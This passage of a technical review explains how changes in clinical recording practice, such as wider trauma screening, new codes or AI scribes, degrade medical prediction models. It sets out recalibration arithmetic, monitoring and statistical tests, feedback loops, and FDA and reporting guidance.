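Ji and colleagues looked more broadly at how often models become less accurate over time. They tested 242 outcomes among more than 1.6 million insured patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, between 2015 and 2020. They counted each combination of an outcome and a year as one task, for a total of 1,010. In 98 tasks (9.7%), a model from the previous year was measurably worse than a new one across all patients. Of these 98, 62 were in 2020. Laboratory results accounted for 32 of the other 36, in some cases because of changes in how the tests were recorded.

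In ordinary years, a one-year-old model was usually about as good as a new one. The study does not show what happens after five or eight years, when small yearly losses could add up.

They also report that the older model did worse in at least one subgroup in 93.0% of tasks. An algorithm found these subgroups by searching for patients whose outcomes the older model predicted less well, and it could use the outcome itself to define a group. One of their examples is people aged 45 to 50 who are later diagnosed with cancer, whom a model would miss if screening had only just begun at 45. A clinic can't identify such a group in advance because it doesn't yet know who will be diagnosed. The 93.0% is a reason to check subgroups, but it does not mean that nearly every model fails for some group that a clinician would recognize.

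There is less evidence on newer kinds of model. Some developers now train a large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, on the coded histories of many patients, then adapt it to particular predictions. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained such models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients and found that predictions built on them worsened less over time. Training on broader data could plausibly help a model stay accurate when one code replaces another.

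*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on patients from 2012–2021 and tested them on patients admitted after 2021. Models trained the standard way performed substantially worse than the study's best-case reference model. Several methods for adapting models to new data narrowed the gap, but the simplest helped very little.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of language models built from 1,000 hospital admissions, 250 from each of four periods. The models had to choose suitable drugs and procedures. The design could reveal a decline in accuracy on later admissions, but the main results combine all four periods into one score, so they can't show any change.

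Testing a language model on later years also requires knowing when its training data ended. Recent models were trained on text written after many of these admissions, including later treatment guidelines. A fair test would use records from after the training cut-off and report results by month. It would also keep the model version and instructions fixed, because a change in either could be mistaken for the model becoming out of date.

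## Updating and monitoring a model in use

When the recorded rate of an outcome moves away from a deployed model's predictions, a clinic has six options. It can leave the model alone, change the score that triggers an alert, recalibrate the model, retrain it on recent records, retrain it on all years of records, adding variables that describe recording practice, or withdraw it. The choice depends on why the rate moved. Recalibration is the quickest way to bring the predictions back in line with the recorded rate, but it can do harm if the rate moved because screening changed.

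### The arithmetic of recalibration

Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match the current recorded rate while keeping patients in the same order. The standard correction works on odds, the chance that a patient has the outcome divided by the chance that the patient doesn't. In the earlier trauma example, recorded prevalence rose from 3.9% to 9.1% after the clinic adopted routine screening, although nobody's history had changed:

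- Odds before: 0.0392 / 0.9608 = 0.0408
- Odds after: 0.0912 / 0.9088 = 0.1004
- Multiplier: 0.1004 / 0.0408 = 2.46

The clinic multiplies every patient's odds by 2.46 and converts the result back to a risk. A patient scored at 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.273, or a risk of 21.5%. If the software alerts clinicians at 20%, this patient now triggers an alert, as does everyone else whose old score was between 9.2% and 20%, although none of them is sicker.

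The clinic could avoid the extra alerts either by keeping the old model and threshold or by recalibrating and raising the threshold to 38.1%, which is what an old score of 20% becomes. Both choices flag the same patients.

The extra alerts may still be correct, because the old scores predicted what clinicians would record, and clinicians had recorded only about a fifth of trauma histories. If the clinic chose the 20% threshold because it had enough staff to follow up the patients it flagged, it should hold the number of alerts steady. If it wanted to assess everyone with at least a 20% chance of having a trauma history, the old scores were too low from the start.

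### Why new screening breaks the correction

The multiplier is right only if the outcome becomes more common while the distribution of features stays the same among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this label shift (the prior probability shift described earlier, with this condition added). They give the example of seasonal flu, which is more common in winter, though winter cases look much like summer ones.

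New screening usually adds cases that differ from those already recorded. Suppose a fifth of the trauma clinic's patients come by psychiatric referral, and staff have always asked all of them about trauma. Staff used to ask 12.5% of the other patients and now ask 75%, so the share of all patients asked rises from 30% to 80%, as in the earlier example. Trauma histories are equally common among referred patients and the others.

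| | Recorded before | Recorded after | Predicted after the odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred patients (20%) | 11.2% | 11.2% | 23.7% |
| Other patients (80%) | 2.1% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| All patients | 3.9% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

The correction more than doubles the predicted risk for referred patients and pushes them over the alert threshold, although nothing has changed for them. It underestimates the risk for all other patients, who account for all the new cases. The clinic would therefore send its extra alerts to referred patients, the one group that staff already screened.

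Comparing the cases recorded before and after the change would reveal the problem, because referred patients made up 57% of recorded cases before and 25% after. Dolin and colleagues describe a formal version of this check, which tests for changes in the features separately among patients with and without the outcome. It needs enough labelled patients in both groups.

A more flexible recalibration also estimates how much to spread out or compress the predictions. That would correct the predictions in this two-group example, but this kind of recalibration cannot help when new screening changes which patients should rank highest.

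Even if staff had extended their questions evenly, the odds correction would be slightly off. Recording a larger share of the same histories multiplies each patient's recorded risk, rather than the odds, by 0.456/0.196, or 2.33. A score of 10% should then become 23.3%, but the odds correction gives 21.5%. A score of 19% should become 44%, but the correction gives 37%.

### Matching the response to the cause

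| What the clinic finds | Response that fits |
|---|---|
| Staff recorded more cases of every kind, and clinicians use only the ranking | Leave the model alone |
| The ranking still works, but staff can't handle the number of alerts | Change the threshold |
| The illness became more common, and new cases resemble old ones | Recalibrate |
| A single break changed what inputs or codes mean, and enough outcomes have built up since | Retrain on recent records |
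| Practice changed gradually or at different times in different clinics, and the screening history is good | Retrain on all years with recording variables |
| The label no longer measures what clinicians need, or the model makes dangerous errors that nobody can explain | Withdraw the model |

The purpose of the model matters too. A hospital that uses predicted codes to forecast its billing can recalibrate after any change in coding.

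Retraining a model only on recent data removes outdated patterns but leaves fewer outcomes to learn from, which was probably the weakness of the single-year models at Mass General Brigham. Xiong and colleagues' ADAPT method is an alternative where frequent retraining is too expensive.

Retraining on all years keeps the sample large, but the model needs a variable that records which patients staff asked the screening questions. When the clinic uses the model, it can set this variable to "asked" for everybody, so that no patient gets a low score simply because nobody has asked yet. The earlier warning about clinicians choosing whom to screen applies here too.

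Some developers favour continual learning, in which the model updates itself as new records arrive. Dolin and colleagues object that it needs a steady supply of correct labels, makes it hard to tell which version produced an error, and can adjust the model to random fluctuations. Another danger is that the model would adapt to a new coding habit before anyone noticed it.

Any updated model should have to outperform the old one at predicting a label that the recording change did not affect. If it is tested only on the new records, a retrained model may look better just because it has learned the new recording practice. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate to block such false improvements.

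A clinic may withdraw a model because it is no longer needed rather than because it failed. For example, a model that predicts who has an undisclosed trauma history loses much of its purpose once the clinic asks every patient about trauma.

### What to monitor

No single measure can separate a change in illness from a change in recording, so a clinic needs several:

| Measure | When it is available | What it can miss |
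|---|---|---|
| Inputs: how often each one is filled in, and its typical values | Same month | Whether predictions have become worse |
| Screening coverage and yield | Same month | Questions that staff ask but do not log |
| Recorded outcome rate | After the prediction period, such as 90 days | Whether illness or recording changed |
| Calibration at low, medium and high risk | After the prediction period | Errors in the recorded outcome itself |
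| A small sample of charts, read by people | A few weeks | Anything patients did not tell staff |

The rows are more informative together than separately. At the trauma clinic, screening coverage rises from 30% to 80% while the yield, the share of asked patients who disclose trauma, stays at 14%. This suggests that wider screening caused the rise in recorded trauma. If coverage and yield had both stayed the same while codes increased, a change in coding would be a more likely cause. A rise in yield at steady coverage could mean more illness, more openness or a different group of patients.

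The chart sample should include randomly chosen patients with and without the code. After the trauma clinic adopts screening, about 2.5% of patients without a code have a disclosure in their notes, so a review of 100 such charts would find two or three. That is too few to track from quarter to quarter, so the clinic would have to pool a year or more of reviews. From the same 100 charts, the clinic can estimate to within about 8 percentage points how often staff asked about trauma, if staff record negative answers.

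Input monitoring has caught at least one recording change. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that predicts hospital admissions at Clalit, an Israeli health care organisation. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in patients' most recent values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Staff traced the shift to a new test kit introduced in March 2023. The values continued to drift for about 18 months, probably because each patient's old result remained the most recent one until their next test.

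The shift did little damage because the input had little influence on the model's output. The example still shows the limits of monitoring by software alone, since the laboratory knew about the new kit months before the alarm and could have reported it sooner.

### Input shifts as an early sign of trouble

Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested whether changes in inputs coincide with changes in a model's performance. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, with 239,246 adult admissions between 2008 and 2019. They trained models for each year to predict death in hospital from age, sex, ethnic group, and broad categories of diagnoses and procedures, and tested each model on patients from all 12 years.

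Separately, they measured how much the inputs differed between years, using the distance-and-map method described earlier. A clustering algorithm divided the years into two groups by their inputs, and then into two groups by the models' performance:

| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2008–2014 | 2015–2019 |
| Share of deaths the random forest caught | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |

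The two divisions differ only in where they place 2014. Both fall close to the switch to ICD-10, and models generally did best on patients from the same side of the switch as their training data. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only that rate would have seen nothing unusual.

The association was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated the 12 years as independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other, and any two things that drift steadily over a decade will tend to split into an early half and a late half. The dates in MIMIC-IV are also accurate only to within a year.

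The study was retrospective and used complete data, so it does not show that a live monitor would have detected the problem in time. The inputs also did not clearly change before performance did. However, a clinic can see the inputs immediately, while it must wait a year for the outcomes of a model that predicts suicide attempts within a year. A shift in inputs is a good reason to start reading charts but does not justify retraining the model.

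### Testing for a meaningful decline

Dolin and colleagues argue that most monitoring of clinical AI is manual and sporadic and begins only after something has gone wrong. They cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose replacing informal checks with statistical tests that have known error rates.

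Their first kind of test compares the data before and after deployment. The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than the clinic can tolerate. With *M₀* for performance at the start, *M₁* for performance now and *τ* for the largest acceptable fall, the clinic assumes that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and acts only when the data contradict this. The clinic has to choose *τ* in advance on medical grounds. Without such a margin, a large hospital would find statistically significant changes all the time, most of them trivial.

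Suppose reviewers confirmed 40% of the alerts they checked in the first period, and the clinic will tolerate a fall of 10 percentage points. With 100 charts in each period and the usual 5% error rate, the confirmed share would have to fall to about 20% to trigger a warning. With 400 charts in each period, the threshold would be about 25%. A small sample can therefore detect a steep fall but not a gradual decline, and a test without a warning does not prove that the model is sound.

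Repeated testing causes false alarms. A clinic that tests 60 inputs every month, each with a 5% false-positive rate, should expect about three a month. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit false alarms across many tests. They also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated among certain patients, since a steady average can hide this.

The hardest part is getting correct outcomes for comparison. Dolin and colleagues suggest having people label the patients about whom the model is least certain, or using substitutes such as billing codes. A clinic that picks charts by uncertainty also needs a separate random sample to estimate overall rates. Billing codes bring back the problem of a changing label, and Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that such substitutes can degrade over time. They leave identifying the causes of a failure to future work. Their tests can show that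 something changed, but the clinic still has to find out whether the patients or the records changed.

### When alerts produce the cases they predict

A model in use can change the records that people later use to judge it. An alert prompts a clinician to ask more questions, which leads to more recorded cases, and those cases then seem to confirm the model's predictions.

Suppose a useless model at the trauma clinic flags everyone from one neighbourhood, where trauma is no more common than elsewhere. The neighbourhood has 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. Clinicians ask all 100 about trauma and, as before screening, 30% of the others:

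- Flagged patients with recorded trauma: 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 11.2%
- Other patients with recorded trauma: 3.9%

Flagged patients appear almost three times as likely to have a trauma history. The model's AUC would seem to be 0.57, but it is actually 0.50. If developers retrained the model on these records, it would treat living in the neighbourhood as a risk factor and flag the same people again.

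Preventing outcomes can produce the opposite error. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a suicide attempt, the patient counts as a false alarm. A successful model may then appear to overestimate risk, and recalibrating it would lower the scores of the patients it helped.

Before launch, a clinic can run the model silently for a few months, collecting outcomes while nobody acts on its scores. After launch, it can ask a random sample of unflagged patients the same questions as flagged ones. In the neighbourhood example, about 11% of them would also have recorded trauma, so the model would no longer appear successful. Sampling unflagged patients is easier to justify than hiding alerts at random, because it gives some patients extra attention without taking any away from others. The record should also show whether a question followed an alert.

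### Retraining on notes drafted by AI

AI scribes complicate retraining because they can change both the inputs and the label. A model retrained on a mixture of notes like those in the Massachusetts comparison could learn that detailed symptom descriptions make a depression code less likely, when the difference actually comes from how the clinic produced the note.

Scribes can also create a feedback loop without any new information from the patient. A scribe may copy an old diagnosis of depression into a new draft. If the diagnosis remains in the signed note, it may enter the training data as a new case. If the retrained model's alert then appears in the record, the scribe may copy that into the next draft too. How often this happens is unknown. Dolin and colleagues list feedback from generative tools among the problems their framework does not yet cover.

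Developers can limit the risk if the clinic has stored the scribe's drafts and version dates. They should leave copied diagnoses out of the label, include scribe use as a recording variable, and report accuracy separately for notes written with and without a scribe. At least part of the test label should come from a source outside the notes, such as a questionnaire that every patient completed. If the same scribe shaped both the inputs and the label, its errors would appear in both, and reproducing them would raise the model's measured accuracy.

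### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI medical device authorised in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The version FDA reissued in August 2025 keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding and covers only software that legally counts as a medical device.

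Several questions in an appendix to the 2024 text bear directly on recording changes. The FDA suggests that manufacturers explain:

- how they will keep their data relevant as clinical practice changes
- whether the reference standard (the label) for an update differs from the one behind the original authorisation
- what will trigger retraining, such as an observed drift in the data
- whether errors in the reference standard tend to coincide with the device's own errors

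The last question applies to both the alert and scribe loops. The FDA also recommends testing an updated device against both the original and the most recent version. If an update fails its acceptance criteria because of the planned change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a separate standard for researchers who publish a prediction model, is a checklist of 27 main items. It covers the dates of the data, how and when researchers assessed the outcome and predictors, any updating of the model, and differences between the development and evaluation data. It also covers whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across social and demographic groups, but it has no item on consistency across years. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist without mentioning that screening doubled halfway through their training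 data. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) adds a tool for assessing how completely studies follow the statement.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging the quality of a model and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Reviewers consider whether researchers defined and assessed predictors and outcomes in a similar way for all participants. If screening expanded during the study, the answer is probably no. Reviewers also consider whether people assessed the outcome without knowing the predictors, which is doubtful when clinicians saw an alert before deciding what to ask. Reviewers can answer these questions well only if someone kept a history of screening and alerts.

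None of these documents requires logging changes in how clinical data are recorded. The FDA guidance cites federal quality rules that require manufacturers to document changes to the device itself, but a manufacturer could comply fully and still have no record that a hospital had rewritten its intake form.

Developments in 2026 have not yet filled this gap. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on monitoring after release. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to follow their performance.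 In December, Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reported a contract for a system to track devices in use.

### A log of recording changes

A clinic can keep such a log before any rule requires it. In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues offer a partial template: forms with fields for label definitions, coding systems, missing data, monitoring, update triggers and a plan for returning to an earlier version. They demonstrated the forms on 498,000 synthetic notes, so nobody yet knows how well busy hospital staff would keep them up to date. The forms also describe datasets and models, whereas changes in recording begin in the clinic.

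The log therefore needs an entry for each change in practice, linked to every model that uses the affected data. Whoever changes a form, code list, laboratory test or scribe should open the entry before the change takes effect, and the person responsible for the model should complete it. An entry for the invented trauma clinic could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start date | 2 March 2026 |
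| Change | Intake form now asks all new patients about trauma. Clinicians previously chose whom to ask. |
| Where | Whole clinic, except home visits, which still use the old paper form |
| Expected effect | More recorded trauma, mainly among patients without a psychiatric referral |
| Models affected | Trauma risk model, version 2.1 (label and one input) |
| Result after six months | Patients asked: 30% → 80%. Disclosed when asked: 14% → 14%. Recorded prevalence: 3.9% → 9.1%. |
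| Do cases look the same? | No. Referred patients fell from 57% to 25% of recorded cases. |
| Chart review | 3 of 100 patients without a code had a disclosure in the notes |
| Likely cause | Wider screening. No sign of a change in patients' histories. |
| Decision | Do not apply the odds correction. Keep version 2.1 and its 20% threshold for now, but hide the percentages from clinicians. Retrain with screening status after 12 months. |
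| Protection against feedback | Mark every trauma question that followed an alert |
| Withdraw if | Reviewers confirm fewer than 20 of 100 alerts |
| Responsible person and next review | Clinical data lead, 1 March 2027 |
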